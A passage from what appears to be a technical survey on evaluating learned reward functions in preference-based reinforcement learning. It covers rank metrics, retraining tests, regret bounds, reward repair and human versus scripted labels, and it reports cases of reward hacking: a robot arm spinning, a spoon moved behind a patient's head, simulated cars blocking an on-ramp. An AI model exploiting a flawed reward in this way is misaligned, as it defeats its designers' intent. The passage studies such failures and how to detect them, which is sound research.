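On Walker, TAC ranks the five methods in the same order as their returns. On Humanoid, it identifies the only method that worked, and the order of the three worst hardly matters because all their agents failed. On Cheetah, TAC correctly ranks RbRL last but reverses the order of the other four. Ignoring ties, PEBBLE's reward ordered about 94% of trajectory pairs correctly and R4's about 80%, yet R4's agents earned 60% higher returns.

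One possible reason is that Kharyal and colleagues computed TAC on trajectories from the agents' training. If they scored each method on its own agent's trajectories, the scores are not comparable. PEBBLE's agents ended at an average return of 464, so the trajectories used to score its reward may have included few runs as fast as those of R4's agents. A TAC of 0.88 would then mean that PEBBLE's reward ranked slow and moderate running well.

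A successful agent may also produce trajectories that are hard to rank. Suppose it plays 60% of its episodes at nearly the same high level, and the learned reward orders those episodes at random but gets every other pair right. Then 36% of all pairs are ordered at random, and TAC is 0.64. But the published areas under the learning curves imply that R4's and PEBBLE's agents averaged about the same share of their final return over training, so there is no clear sign that R4's agents spent longer at a steady high level.

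R4's ratings may have contributed too. Late in training, the simulated teacher put all Cheetah returns from 600 to 800 into one class, so R4's loss did not penalize misordering runs within that range, where its agents ended up. Such a reward can still train an agent to reach that range. The returns also depend on R4's own rules for when to request labels and which clips to show, not only on the learned reward.

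A fairer comparison would pool trajectories from all five methods and score every reward on the same pool. Each reward would then have to rank the behaviour that the other rewards encouraged.

### Agreement on steps, trajectories and policies

The choice of items to compare matters, as does the choice of agents that produce them. *LEMUR* describes a method that learns a separate reward from each of several teachers with conflicting preferences, such as one who wants a robot to run fast and one who wants it to save energy. The paper measures agreement with the teachers' true rewards at several levels for LEMUR and two other methods: PbMORL, which pools all the teachers' labels in one model, and FPbRL, which learns to favour whichever teacher is worst off.

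For the highest level, the evaluation runs the trained policies and ranks the resulting episodes by return, once using plain sums of rewards (Kendall's tau-b) and once using discounted sums (TAC). All values are averages over two scripted teachers.

| Task | Items compared | LEMUR | PbMORL | FPbRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Single steps, Spearman | 0.945 | 0.512 | 0.648 |
| | Steps within an episode, correlation | 0.947 | 0.585 | 0.714 |
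| | Policy rollouts, tau-b | 0.914 | 0.347 | 0.933 |
| | Policy rollouts, TAC | 0.856 | 0.343 | 0.933 |
| Cheetah | Single steps, Spearman | 0.710 | 0.701 | 0.512 |
| | Steps within an episode, correlation | 0.858 | 0.866 | 0.494 |
| | Policy rollouts, tau-b | 0.939 | 0.945 | 0.567 |
| | Policy rollouts, TAC | 0.898 | 0.903 | 0.633 |
| Drawer closing | Single steps, Spearman | 0.520 | 0.231 | 0.085 |
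| | Steps within an episode, correlation | 0.340 | 0.339 | 0.358 |
| | Policy rollouts, tau-b | 0.359 | 0.291 | −0.167 |
| | Policy rollouts, TAC | 0.347 | 0.300 | 0.167 |

On Hopper, LEMUR's reward is far better than FPbRL's on single steps, but FPbRL's is better on whole episodes. This can happen because errors that vary at random from step to step mostly cancel when summed over an episode. Suppose one policy earns 1 point per step and another earns 1.5, and the learned reward adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 to every step. The learned reward then scores a step of the better policy above a step of the worse one only 53% of the time, but it ranks two 1,000-step episodes correctly 99% of the time.

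Small errors that are always in the same direction have the opposite effect. Suppose a slow gait earns 0 and 10 on alternate steps, a faster gait earns 0.5 and 10.5, and the learned reward is 1 point too low on every step of the faster gait. The Pearson correlation over steps is 0.995, because both rewards rise and fall with each stride. But over 100 steps, the faster gait's true return is 50 points higher than the slow gait's, while its learned return is 50 points lower.

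A learned reward can therefore agree closely with the true reward on the order of steps but not of episodes, or the reverse. *LEMUR* justifies its main measure, Spearman correlation over steps, by arguing that preferences determine a reward only up to an order-preserving transformation. That argument doesn't extend to sums of rewards over an episode, because such a transformation can change their order, as T-REX's sigmoid can.

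The last two rows for each task use the same policies and differ only in discounting, which can matter a lot. For FPbRL on the drawer task, agreement changes from −0.167 to 0.167. With a discount factor of 0.99 and episodes of 500 steps, the first 100 steps carry 64% of the weight, so TAC mostly reflects how an episode begins. An evaluator who cares whether the drawer ends up closed should also look at the undiscounted figure.

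FPbRL scored 0.933 on Hopper, but its agent made little progress there. The reward may not be the cause, because FPbRL trained its agent with a different algorithm from LEMUR's, which usually needs more experience. The score may also rest on very few comparisons. Its standard deviation over seeds is zero, which is more likely with a handful of policies than with many varied episodes. If the test ranked six policies once for each of the two teachers, 0.933 would correspond to one wrongly ordered pair out of 30.

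### Large and small gaps

A rank measure also depends on how far apart the items are under the true reward, whatever the items are. Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding DINO*, break pairwise accuracy down by this gap. Their model takes two camera images of a robot arm and a written goal, and outputs a score for the current state. They trained it on pairs of states from 24 simulated tasks, labelled by the tasks' own reward functions, so the items are single steps.

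On newly collected trajectories, accuracy exceeded 80% when the true rewards differed by between 6% and 70% of the task's range. It was lower for both smaller and larger gaps. Krack and colleagues attribute the drop at larger gaps to how they collected the data. Once the expert program had solved a task, it switched to random actions, which might make the gripper drop the object. The images just before and just after the object slips look almost the same, but the rewards are very different, so the pair can be hard for a model that sees only images.

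A single accuracy figure averages over these gaps, so it depends on the mix of close and distant pairs in the test set. Suppose a reward orders 60% of close pairs and 95% of distant pairs correctly. Its accuracy is 67% on a test set with 80% close pairs and 88% on one with 20%, so two papers can report different figures for the same reward.

Krack and colleagues also computed Kendall's tau within single trajectories. It was much higher for expert trajectories than for random ones, although the model had trained on both. They state that tau considers only consecutive pairs, but their printed formula sums over all pairs in the trajectory. They also explain the gap in a better way: a robot acting at random earns little reward throughout, so most of its states differ very little in reward. An untrained agent visits such states first, and a high tau on expert trajectories is little evidence that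 the model ranks them correctly.

The two measures diverged when the model scored drawer closing after training only on drawer opening. Pairwise accuracy was 0.51, no better than guessing, while tau was 0.47. Krack and colleagues attribute the poor results to the true reward for closing, which is zero almost everywhere in random trajectories. These zeros could easily lower tau, since the model gives different scores to states with equal true rewards. They explain the low accuracy less well if the accuracy test left out pairs with nearly equal rewards, as the main test did.

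The size of the score differences was also informative. Krack and colleagues divided the differences by one fitted constant, which in this case corrected most of the scale mismatch, and converted the results into probabilities that one state was better than another. These probabilities had an average error of 4.3 percentage points.

For training, they used the score as a shaping potential on top of a success reward. In theory, a wrong ordering could then slow learning but not change the agent's best policy, though this guarantee fails when the cameras miss part of the scene. The agent could solve most of the eight tasks with the shaped reward or the original dense reward, but not with the success reward alone. None of the rewards solved the assembly task.

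### Ranking trajectories instead of training policies

The practical argument for stopping at a ranking is that training a policy may be slow, expensive or dangerous. Muslimani and colleagues (2025) add that engineers who judge rewards by the policies they train may fit the reward to one algorithm or one version of the environment. They also note that two rewards with the same best policy can rank mediocre behaviour differently, which matters if an agent has to learn while it is in use.

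These concerns are especially relevant to *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026), which learns rewards for pandemic lockdowns, insulin doses and motorway driving. Language models first propose measurable features, such as the share of the population in critical condition. The method then generates trajectories, each described only by its feature totals, and learns feature weights from preferences between these trajectories. It doesn't need to run a policy to collect data.

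Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues evaluate the learned reward by computing its TAC with the true reward on 500 real trajectories. The trajectories all start from the same state, so shaping does not affect the comparison. They come from successive versions of a policy trained on the true reward. By this measure, the learned rewards matched the true reward better than rewards a language model wrote directly, even when the model had a very detailed description of the goal.

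TAC over a full set of trajectories can be high even when the learned reward misranks the best ones. Five hundred trajectories form 124,750 pairs. If the learned reward reversed the order of the best 50 trajectories and ranked everything else correctly, TAC would still be 0.98, because pairs among those 50 make up only about 1% of the total. Also reporting TAC for the top tenth alone would reveal the errors, because it would be −1.

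A single exploit is even harder to detect. Suppose the learned reward gives its highest return to the worst trajectory, perhaps one from a lockdown policy that keeps recorded cases low by some unwanted means. If that trajectory is among the 500, the learned reward misorders 499 pairs and TAC falls from 1 to 0.992. But a policy trained on the true reward is unlikely to produce that trajectory, as with the D-REX episodes, and if the sample doesn't include it, TAC will be 1.

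The R4 results support the same caution. TAC separated working rewards from failed ones on Walker and Humanoid, but on Cheetah it would have led an engineer to choose PEBBLE's reward over R4's. Using a ranking to reject bad rewards before training takes little computation. To choose among the rewards that pass, an evaluator can train a policy on each in a simulator, if one exists, and add the policies' trajectories to the test, as with EPIC.

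## Rewards that fit the labels and train poor policies

A learned reward can order nearly every pair in a test set correctly, yet an agent trained on it can still fail at its task. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) reports this in three simulated robot tasks, even with more than 50,000 labels per task and a scripted teacher that made no mistakes.

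### Three robots that failed

In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must bring its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot arm brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a patient's arm. Tien and colleagues first trained an expert on each task's true reward. They then replaced a set share of the expert's actions with random ones, varying the share from none to all, to get trajectories with a wide range of quality. The scripted teacher compared every pair among 324 trajectories by true return, which gave 52,326 labels. The test set contained 1,770 pairs from 60 other trajectories. After training the reward network on the labels, Tien and colleagues trained new policies on the learned reward for a million steps, with three random seeds.

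| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | True return, trained on learned reward | True return, trained on true reward | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | −42.7 | −5.6 | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | −27.4 | 128.9 | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | −47.2 | 248.4 | 1% | 97% |

Tien and colleagues scored the failed and successful policies with the learned reward to check whether the training algorithm was at fault. In Reacher, the failed policy had a learned return of 45.0 and the successful one had 3.4. The failed policy also scored higher in the other two tasks, so the algorithm had optimized the learned reward, and the reward itself was wrong. On HalfCheetah, the same check suggested that the algorithm had failed. With the full set of labels, the policy trained on the learned reward had a learned return of only 191, compared with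 816 for the policy trained on the true reward. An evaluator who already has one good policy can run this check without further training.

More labels helped only in some tasks. When the number of labels increased from 780 to 52,326, the success rate rose from 6% to 60% in Feeding but stayed near zero in Itch Scratching. In Reacher, the learned reward's test accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.6%, while the policy's true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7.

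### What the networks had learned

Reacher's true reward depends only on the distance from fingertip to target and on the force at the joints. The network also received the joint angles, the target's coordinates and the speed of each joint. Inputs like these, which don't affect the true reward, are called distractor features. Speed correlated slightly with reward in the training data, so the network gave it a small positive weight. The arm trained on this learned reward folded up and spun very fast.

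A weight that hardly matters in the training data can dominate the reward outside that data. Suppose the network adds 0.1 to the reward per unit of speed. If speeds in the training data stay below 5, this adds less than 0.5 per step and rarely changes the order of two trajectories. But an arm that spins at a speed of 100 earns an extra 10 per step.

The Reacher policy improved greatly when Tien and colleagues removed all the distractor features, and it did worse the more of them they left in. Removing distractors did not help in Feeding, because the error there involved a feature that does matter. Most training trajectories approached the mouth from the front, so the network could fit the labels by rewarding the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth instead of the distance between them. The robot then moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. Hardly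 any trajectory in the data went there, so the test pairs could not reveal the error.

Itch Scratching was harder still. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right spot, has moved far enough since the last contact and does not press too hard. The network had all the inputs it needed to identify a scratch, but it did not learn to do so even with more data, more capacity and no distractors. Performance rose sharply when Tien and colleagues added an input that signals a completed scratch. However, an engineer who can compute that input has already written much of the reward by hand.

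### Larger networks, noisy labels and missing inputs

Larger reward networks did not reliably train better policies. With the full set of labels, performance on Feeding improved steadily as the network grew, while performance on Reacher improved at first and then fell below its starting level. Tien and colleagues measured the EPIC distance from the true reward for one small and one large network. The large network was closer on the kind of data used for reward learning (0.210 against 0.233) but further away on the states that policies visited during training (0.707 against 0.598). On those states, the large network's reward was therefore almost unrelated to the true one.

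Rewards learned from noisy labels can have high test accuracy and still train poor policies. Tien and colleagues tested four of B-Pref's faulty teachers, with a milder version of Myopic. Stoc mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs. Rewards learned from Stoc and Skip had test accuracies at least as high as the Oracle's but trained far worse policies. Some rewards with 99.5% validation accuracy did worse than others with 98.5% that were learned from fewer labels. In Feeding, the reward learned from Stoc was closer to the true reward than the Oracle's was on the training distribution (a distance of 0.136 against 0.165), but further from it on the policy's own states (0.164 against 0.130). These gaps are small and come from three seeds.

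The harm from Skip is surprising because its labels are never wrong and it seemed to help on Quadruped in B-Pref. The results may differ because B-Pref's agents kept producing new clips to label. Tien and colleagues collected all their trajectories in advance, so nothing replaced the evidence about poor behaviour that was lost with each skipped pair.

A direct comparison did detect one failure. When the reward network in Feeding could not observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, succeeding in only 4% of attempts. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded in 99% with the same limited view. The EPIC distance was already 0.684 on the training distribution, compared with 0.165 for a learned reward with all the inputs. A policy trained on that second reward succeeded in 97% of attempts, far above the 60% in the table. The second reward probably came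 from a larger network, so network size may explain part of the original Feeding failure.

### Higher rank agreement with a worse policy

Kendall's tau shares this weakness with accuracy on pairs. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (Mattson, Aribandi and Brown, 2024) compares Kendall's tau with the performance of trained agents. In the task, an agent with one of four bodies (a short, medium or long stick, or a gripper) pushes three blocks into a goal zone. Mattson and colleagues used different methods to learn rewards from videos of three of the bodies, then trained the medium stick on those rewards.

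The starting point was XIRL, an earlier method. XIRL matches moments at the same stage of a task across videos, then rewards an agent for approaching the final stage. It assumes that every video ends in success. XIRL-Buckets drops this assumption and sorts the videos into groups of similar quality, then matches only within each group. X-RLHF fits a Bradley-Terry model to 5,000 scripted labels, and the goal classifier learns to distinguish images of the finished task from other images. The table compares returns over 400 test videos of the medium stick with the results of training over five seeds.

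| Learned reward | Kendall's tau | Pairwise accuracy | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-RLHF | 0.80 | 85% | good |
| XIRL, successful videos only | 0.78 | 84% | best |
| XIRL, mixed videos | 0.61 | 75% | no block near the zone |
| Goal classifier | 0.61 | 76% | poor |
| XIRL-Buckets | 0.52 | 71% | about as good as X-RLHF |

XIRL-Buckets had the lowest agreement in the table but trained a much better agent than two rewards with higher agreement. XIRL on mixed videos probably failed because it matched the ends of failed videos with the ends of successful ones. In one failed attempt, its reward rose sharply at the end although the agent had achieved nothing. Such an error lowers rank agreement somewhat, but an agent trained on the reward can learn to seek out exactly those states and fail the task.

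The true reward has perfect rank agreement with itself, but it also trained a worse agent than XIRL did on successful videos. It rewards only blocks inside the zone, so an agent that has not yet delivered one gets no guidance. XIRL's reward rises gradually as the agent progresses toward a delivery. Rank agreement with the true reward does not measure this guidance, so even an accurate tau cannot fully predict how well an agent will learn.

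### The retraining test

Training a policy gives a more direct test, but the choice of policy matters. Many methods train the agent and the reward together, and researchers report how well that agent does. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, call this agent the sampler because it supplies the clips for labelling. They freeze the finished reward, train a new agent (the relearner) on it from scratch, and measure the relearner's true return. Ibarz and colleagues had done the same with Atari rewards, but McKinney and colleagues also looked for conditions that make the failure worse.

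One experiment on HalfCheetah trained the reward network on 2,000 comparisons of 50-step segments, with labels drawn from the Bradley-Terry model. It varied how long the sampler trained between rounds of labelling, up to a total of eight million steps, while keeping the number of labels fixed. Ten rewards were learned in each setting, and five relearners were trained on each reward. Longer training produced better samplers and worse relearners, so an evaluator who looked only at the sampler would have picked the setting with the least reusable rewards.

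McKinney and colleagues plot this drop but do not give its size. The two AIRL rewards in PointMaze failed in the same way, and the new policies there did far worse than the original ones.

The likely cause is the mix of segments. A sampler that trains for eight million steps soon runs well, so most of its labelled segments show good running. When the sampler trains for only one million steps, the segments cover the whole range from bad to good. A relearner starts with bad behaviour, so it needs a reward that is accurate for bad behaviour. McKinney and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and did not test it by changing the mix directly.

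The effect did not appear in a small grid world, where training the sampler for longer left the relearners about as good as before. The EPIC distance from the true reward still rose after 400,000 steps, so a growing distance did not indicate worse retraining in that case.

In another grid world, the design of the learned reward mattered more. A wall with a narrow gap divides the grid into an inside and an outside half, and the agent should stay inside. The sampler mostly stays there, so the outside half gets few labels and the network's outputs for it are close to arbitrary. If any outside cell has a higher learned reward than every inside cell, a relearner will go to it. With a single reward network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, and almost as many did much worse, earning true returns near zero. With the average of five networks, every relearner did at least as well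 as its sampler. The samplers were about equally good in both cases.

Averaging works here because the networks make different errors where they have no data. If each network's error in an outside cell is independent with a standard deviation of 5, the error of a five-network average has a standard deviation of about 2.2 and is less likely to exceed the best inside reward. Averaging cannot remove an error that all the networks share, such as the signed distance in Feeding. McKinney and colleagues showed the benefit only in this grid world, over 20 seeds.

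An engineer who needs only one policy for one environment can keep the sampler and discard the reward, even if the reward fails the retraining test. The test matters when the engineer wants to train a different agent with the reward later, or claims to have recovered what the teacher wanted.

### What a low training error guarantees

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) explain these failures mathematically in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They prove that if the training distribution covers every transition, a low enough average error on that distribution guarantees low regret. But the required error can be extremely small, because it depends on the probability of the rarest transition.

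A simple version of the argument shows why. Let ε be the learned reward's average absolute error on the training distribution, and suppose that every possible transition has a probability of at least d. The error on any single transition is then at most ε/d, because a larger one would by itself push the average above ε. With a discount factor γ, the learned return of any policy is off by at most ε/(d(1 − γ)). Choosing the wrong policy can involve one such error for the best policy and one for the chosen policy, so

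$$\text{regret}\le\frac{2\varepsilon}{d\,(1-\gamma)}$$

If the rarest transition makes up one thousandth of the data and γ is 0.9, keeping regret below 1 point requires an average error below 0.00005. In a task with a million possible transitions, the rarest makes up at most one millionth of the data, so the error limit is at least a thousand times smaller.

The second result, however, is that no fixed error threshold is safe for every training distribution. Suppose that some bad policy uses only transitions that together make up less than a share ε of the training data. Then a learned reward can make this policy optimal even though its average error is below ε times the range of the true reward. One such reward equals the true reward everywhere except on the bad policy's transitions, where it equals the true reward's maximum value.

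The following example needs only one choice among three actions.

| Action | Share of training data | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49.95% | 1 | 1 |
| B | 49.95% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.1% | 0 | 2 |

The average error is 0.002. If an evaluator draws pairs from the same data, the learned reward correctly orders 99.6% of those with different actions. But a policy trained on it always chooses C and loses 1 point, the most it can lose. Only about 3 or 4 pairs in a test set of 1,770 would reveal the mistake. If C made up one millionth of the data, the average error would fall to 0.000002, the test set would almost certainly contain no such pair, and the loss would still be 1 point. The Mirage reward in PointMaze had the same weakness.

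These worst-case results show that a reward with low error can still lead to a bad policy, but they don't show how often real networks make errors of this kind. The Reacher and Feeding experiments show that such errors can occur even when nobody designs the reward to fail.

### Broader data and newer labels

The theorem and the HalfCheetah experiment both suggest covering more behaviour. In HalfCheetah, rewards learned from a wider mix of segments trained better relearners. In Reacher, however, Tien and colleagues found that simply adding thousands of trajectory pairs from the same noisy experts did not help. Trajectories from partly trained agents, as used in T-REX, worked no better.

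Another remedy is to collect labels as the policy changes, as Christiano and colleagues did, but it does not always work. Tien and colleagues started with their existing labels and ran 50 rounds. In each round, they took ten trajectories from the latest policy, compared them with one another and with the old ones, and updated the reward and the policy. The policy remained poor even though test error stayed very low.

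In the grid world of *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025), the true reward gives a robot a point the first time it visits each tomato plant. Trajectories that visit more plants always win the comparison, but after 1,800 labels the network had learned to reward every entry into a plant's cell, and the robot stayed at a single plant. Its performance rose and fell as further labels arrived, so without the true reward an engineer would not have known when to stop.

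### Penalties for leaving familiar behaviour

If a learned reward's errors lie outside its training data, an engineer can penalise the agent for going there, as the KL penalty does to limit over-optimisation of language-model rewards. Tien and colleagues tried a version of this by training a second network to distinguish the reward's training data from the policy's behaviour. They used it to estimate the KL divergence between the two and subtracted that estimate from the reward. None of the four penalty weights they tried, from 0.01 to 10, helped. The agent learned to exploit the second network too, and performance got worse. This test does not show that other penalties would fail, because the second network stayed fixed while the policy changed.

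Fluri and colleagues prove that regularisation towards a reference policy does not always remove the mismatch. The formula for two actions from the section on reward scale shows how this can happen. Suppose a reference model gives a harmful response once in 10,000 attempts. The true reward of this response is 1 point lower than that of the usual one, but the learned reward is 3 points higher. The average error under the reference model is only 0.0004. With a penalty weight of 0.2, the optimal policy gives the harmful response 99.7% of the time. A weight of 0.5 reduces this to about 4%, but it also limits real improvements.

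The quality of the reference policy then limits how well the penalty works. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested such penalties on four tasks with mediocre reference policies. A strong penalty keeps the agent close to mediocre behaviour, and a weak one lets it exploit the reward. They chose the penalty's type and weight using the true reward, which a real user could not do, and their own method still outperformed the penalties.

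### Repairing a hand-written reward

That method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), starts from a human-written reward and learns a correction g to add to it. In each round, it trains a policy on the corrected reward and has the teacher compare that policy's trajectories with those of the reference policy. If the trained policy exploits a flaw in the corrected reward, the comparison is likely to reveal it.

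The correction minimises the Bradley-Terry loss plus two penalties:

$$L(g)=L_{\text{pref}}+\lambda_1\,\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{right}}\left[g(\tau_1)^2+g(\tau_2)^2\right]+\lambda_2\,\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{wrong}}\left[g(\tau_{\text{winner}})^2\right]$$

The first mean covers pairs that the hand-written reward orders correctly, and it penalizes changes to either trajectory's reward. The second covers pairs that the hand-written reward orders wrongly, and it penalizes only changes to the preferred trajectory's reward. Suppose the hand-written reward gives an exploit 10 points and an ordinary trajectory 6, and the teacher prefers the ordinary one. The correction with the lowest penalty is to lower the exploit's reward below 6. Raising the ordinary trajectory's reward above 10 would also fit the label, but it would teach the agent to copy the reference policy and stop exploring. Training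 with the Bradley-Terry loss alone had this effect in the tomato task and gave less stable results in all four tasks.

The tasks were tomato watering, traffic control, insulin dosing and pandemic lockdowns, each with a hand-written reward that leads to bad behaviour. In traffic control, for example, the reward is the average speed of all vehicles, and the controlled cars learn to block the on-ramp to keep motorway traffic fast. Over three seeds, PBRR matched or beat every alternative in every task and always outperformed the reference policy. The alternatives included learning a reward from scratch and learning a correction without the two penalties or the comparisons with a reference policy. PBRR also worked about as well when the reference policy was an untrained network.

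A program generated all the labels. Each round used 361 comparisons for tomatoes and traffic, 1,521 for insulin and 6,241 for the pandemic, which would be a lot of work for a person even though the pairs reuse the same trajectories. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that, in the limit, the repaired reward's best policy is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes unlimited, error-free labels based on how far each trajectory falls short of the best actions, but the experiments used noisy labels based on returns. The guarantee is also very weak when the reference policy is an untrained network.

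PBRR has passed a version of the retraining test. New policies trained on the repaired rewards came close to the best achievable return in the traffic, insulin and pandemic tasks. When training ran longer than it had during the repair, the pandemic policies improved further, but the insulin policies eventually got worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore advise training a new policy for about as many steps as policies were trained for during the repair.

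## Whether scripted teachers label as people do

In nearly all the experiments so far, a program produced the labels by adding up a known reward. People can disagree with such a program for two reasons. They may want something the reward leaves out, such as a steady gait, or they may want what the reward describes but judge a clip by something other than the total reward earned in it. Only the second reason counts against the assumption that people compare summed rewards.

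### The same clips, labelled by people and by a program

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, drew random pairs of clips from recorded behaviour and had both people and a program label which clip was better. The recordings covered AntMaze, where a four-legged robot walks to a goal in a maze, two locomotion tasks (the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d), and a robot arm that lifts a cube or moves a can. Each clip lasted three seconds, or 100 steps, and each dataset supplied between 100 and 1,000 pairs. The human labellers were the researchers themselves, who could also call a pair equal. The program always chose the clip with the higher total task reward.

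The human labellers followed written instructions that differ from the task rewards. In AntMaze, an ant that has fallen or is moving away from the goal should lose the comparison even if it is closer to the goal than the other ant. In Hopper, an unsteady landing should count against a clip even if the robot travelled further.

In one AntMaze pair, the person took into account which way the ant was heading, but the program did not. A program could miss this if its reward at each step were minus the distance to the goal. An ant that walks from 3 metres away to 5 metres away would average −4 per step, and one that walks from 7 metres to 5 would average −6. The program would rate the first ant higher, even though that ant is moving away from the goal.

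Kim and colleagues describe the disagreement between people and program as "quite high" in every task. Some of it follows from the instructions, which told people to penalise things the reward ignores. The AntMaze figure is also hard to interpret. In one example, the paper says the program prefers a flipped ant because it is closer to the goal, but it also describes the AntMaze reward as zero except within a fixed distance of the goal. Under that reward, most clips would have zero reward, and the program's formula has no rule for ties, so many of its labels would be arbitrary.

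### What the change of teacher did to the agents

For each set of labels, Kim and colleagues trained three kinds of reward network. The simplest scores each step on its own. A recurrent network also uses earlier steps in the clip. Their own network, Preference Transformer, uses earlier steps too and gives each step a weight, so that a fall can count for more than the walking before it. All agents then learned from the recorded data with the same algorithm, implicit Q-learning (IQL). The table gives average scores over eight runs. For AntMaze and locomotion, a score of 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches an expert. For the arm, the scores are success percentages.

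| Tasks | Reward network | Scripted labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | Single steps | 26.3 | 20.2 |
| | Recurrent | 39.0 | 24.3 |
| | Preference Transformer | 50.0 | 49.4 |
| Locomotion | Single steps | 79.6 | 62.4 |
| | Recurrent | 85.6 | 71.0 |
| | Preference Transformer | 80.1 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | Single steps | 77.3 | 72.8 |
| | Recurrent | 73.4 | 68.7 |
| | Preference Transformer | 77.6 | 74.7 |

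(One scripted AntMaze result for Preference Transformer repeats the recurrent network's exactly and looks like a copying slip, but it affects the average by only about half a point.)

On locomotion, Preference Transformer did no better than the simplest network with scripted labels, but led by 21 points with human labels. This reversal comes from a single dataset, which mixes expert and mediocre Hopper recordings. Preference Transformer scored 39 there with scripted labels and 69 with human labels, with standard deviations of about 30. Without that dataset, the three networks rank in the same order with either kind of label.

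The averages also hide large changes in opposite directions. When human labels replaced scripted ones, Preference Transformer's AntMaze average barely changed, but its score rose from 23 to 42 on one large-maze dataset and fell from 45 to 20 on another.

All these scores measure the task reward, which the program also used to label the clips. If people prefer a slower but steadier robot, an agent that behaves as they want may score worse. Kim and colleagues therefore also compared the trained AntMaze agents by eye, without knowing which reward had trained which agent. They preferred the agents from Preference Transformer more often. The researchers were again the judges, and they skipped pairs in which both agents had failed equally.

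### The effect depends on the training algorithm

An, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, tested the two kinds of labels with a different method. Their algorithm, DPPO, has no reward function. It trains a network to predict which of two clips a person would prefer, uses the predictions to label many more pairs, and then trains a policy whose actions are closer to those in the preferred clips. (It is a different method from DPO, which trains language models.)

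For comparison, An and colleagues trained agents on Preference Transformer's rewards with two algorithms, IQL and conservative Q-learning (CQL). With human labels, DPPO averaged 78.8 on six locomotion datasets, the IQL agents 67.8 and the CQL agents 62.2. With scripted labels, DPPO and the IQL agents scored about the same as with human labels, but the CQL agents did much worse. An and colleagues conclude that researchers should not treat the two kinds of labels as interchangeable.

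The CQL result is surprising, because the program's labels agree perfectly with the reward that determines the score. One possible reason is that human labels contain information about what happens after a clip ends. A person who marks down an unsteady landing is in effect predicting a fall, which will lose the robot points later. The program counts only the points within the clip. But this wouldn't explain why the IQL agents, which used the same kind of reward network, were unaffected.

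Results can also differ greatly when the teacher stays the same. On a Hopper dataset of a partly trained agent's practice, Kim and colleagues report a score of 84.5 for Preference Transformer, while An and colleagues report 59.7. Both used IQL and the same 500 human labels. That 25-point gap is larger than most of the differences between scripted and human labels in the table.

*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports another contradictory result on the same Hopper dataset. Its method starts from ten labelled pairs per task and uses a pretrained video model to extend those labels to thousands of pairs that look similar. Most of its simulated tests use scripted labels. With scripted labels, the method scored 108.1 on the Walker2d dataset that mixes expert and mediocre behaviour, close to the 109.9 of an agent trained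 on the true reward. But the paper switches to human labels for the Hopper dataset, because scripted ones "remain ineffective across baselines" even in large numbers. Its headline locomotion average of 92.8 therefore combines three results from scripted labels with one from human labels.

The explanation for the switch is hard to reconcile with other results. In the same paper, a comparison method that receives scripted labels for the additional pairs scored 91.3 on that dataset. In earlier experiments by Kim and colleagues, the simplest reward network scored 62.8 on the dataset with scripted labels and only 11.6 with human labels. Whether scripted or human labels are more useful evidently depends on the rest of the method.

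The AntMaze results have a separate problem, a bug in the benchmark that led An and colleagues to leave AntMaze out. The recorded ants had a new random goal in each episode, but the test environment always uses the same one. When the researchers corrected the environment to match the recordings, the score of IQL agents trained on the true reward fell from 62.0 to 1.5 on one dataset. If the people and the program in the earlier study labelled the same clip using different goals, some of their disagreement came from the bug.

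### Judging a clip by its regret

None of these experiments can separate what people want from how they judge a clip. Knox and colleagues concentrate on the second question. They propose that people judge a clip by how far its actions fall short of the best ones available, which they call its regret. Let V*(s) be the highest expected return that an agent can still earn from state s. If nothing is random, the regret of a segment that starts in s₀, ends in sₙ and has return G is

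$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=V^*(s_0)-\left[\,G(\sigma)+V^*(s_n)\,\right]$$

The bracket adds the points already earned to the most the agent can still earn. Regret is zero if every action was the best available, and positive otherwise. The probability of preferring a segment follows the same logistic curve as in the Bradley-Terry model, but with the difference in regret instead of the difference in return.

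In the delivery game, the two rules can choose different segments. Suppose a van is 6 steps from its destination on plain white road, with a coin in a cell behind it. Reaching the destination earns 50 points, and coins do not disappear. In the first segment, the van drives three steps towards the destination. In the second, it moves back onto the coin, returns to its starting cell and moves onto the coin again.

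| | Drives to the destination | Shuttles past the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | −1, −1, −1 | 0, −1, 0 |
| Return | −3 | −1 |
| Best possible return from the start | 45 | 45 |
| Best possible return from the end | 48 | 44 |
| Regret | 0 | 2 |

With a rationality constant of 1, a teacher who compares returns prefers the shuttling van 88% of the time, while one who compares regret prefers the other van equally often. Knox and colleagues give a more dramatic example: one car speeds towards a wall it has not yet hit, and another avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first car has the higher return because its crash comes after the clip ends.

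The negative of the regret is G(σ) + V*(sₙ) − V*(s₀), which is the segment's return after potential shaping with V* as the potential. A reward function learned on the wrong assumption that people compare returns will therefore tend to be a shaped version of the true reward, again up to a constant per step. An agent trained on it can still learn a good policy, because shaping preserves the best policies, but an evaluator should remove the shaping before comparing the two rewards.

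### Luck, and what regret labels determine

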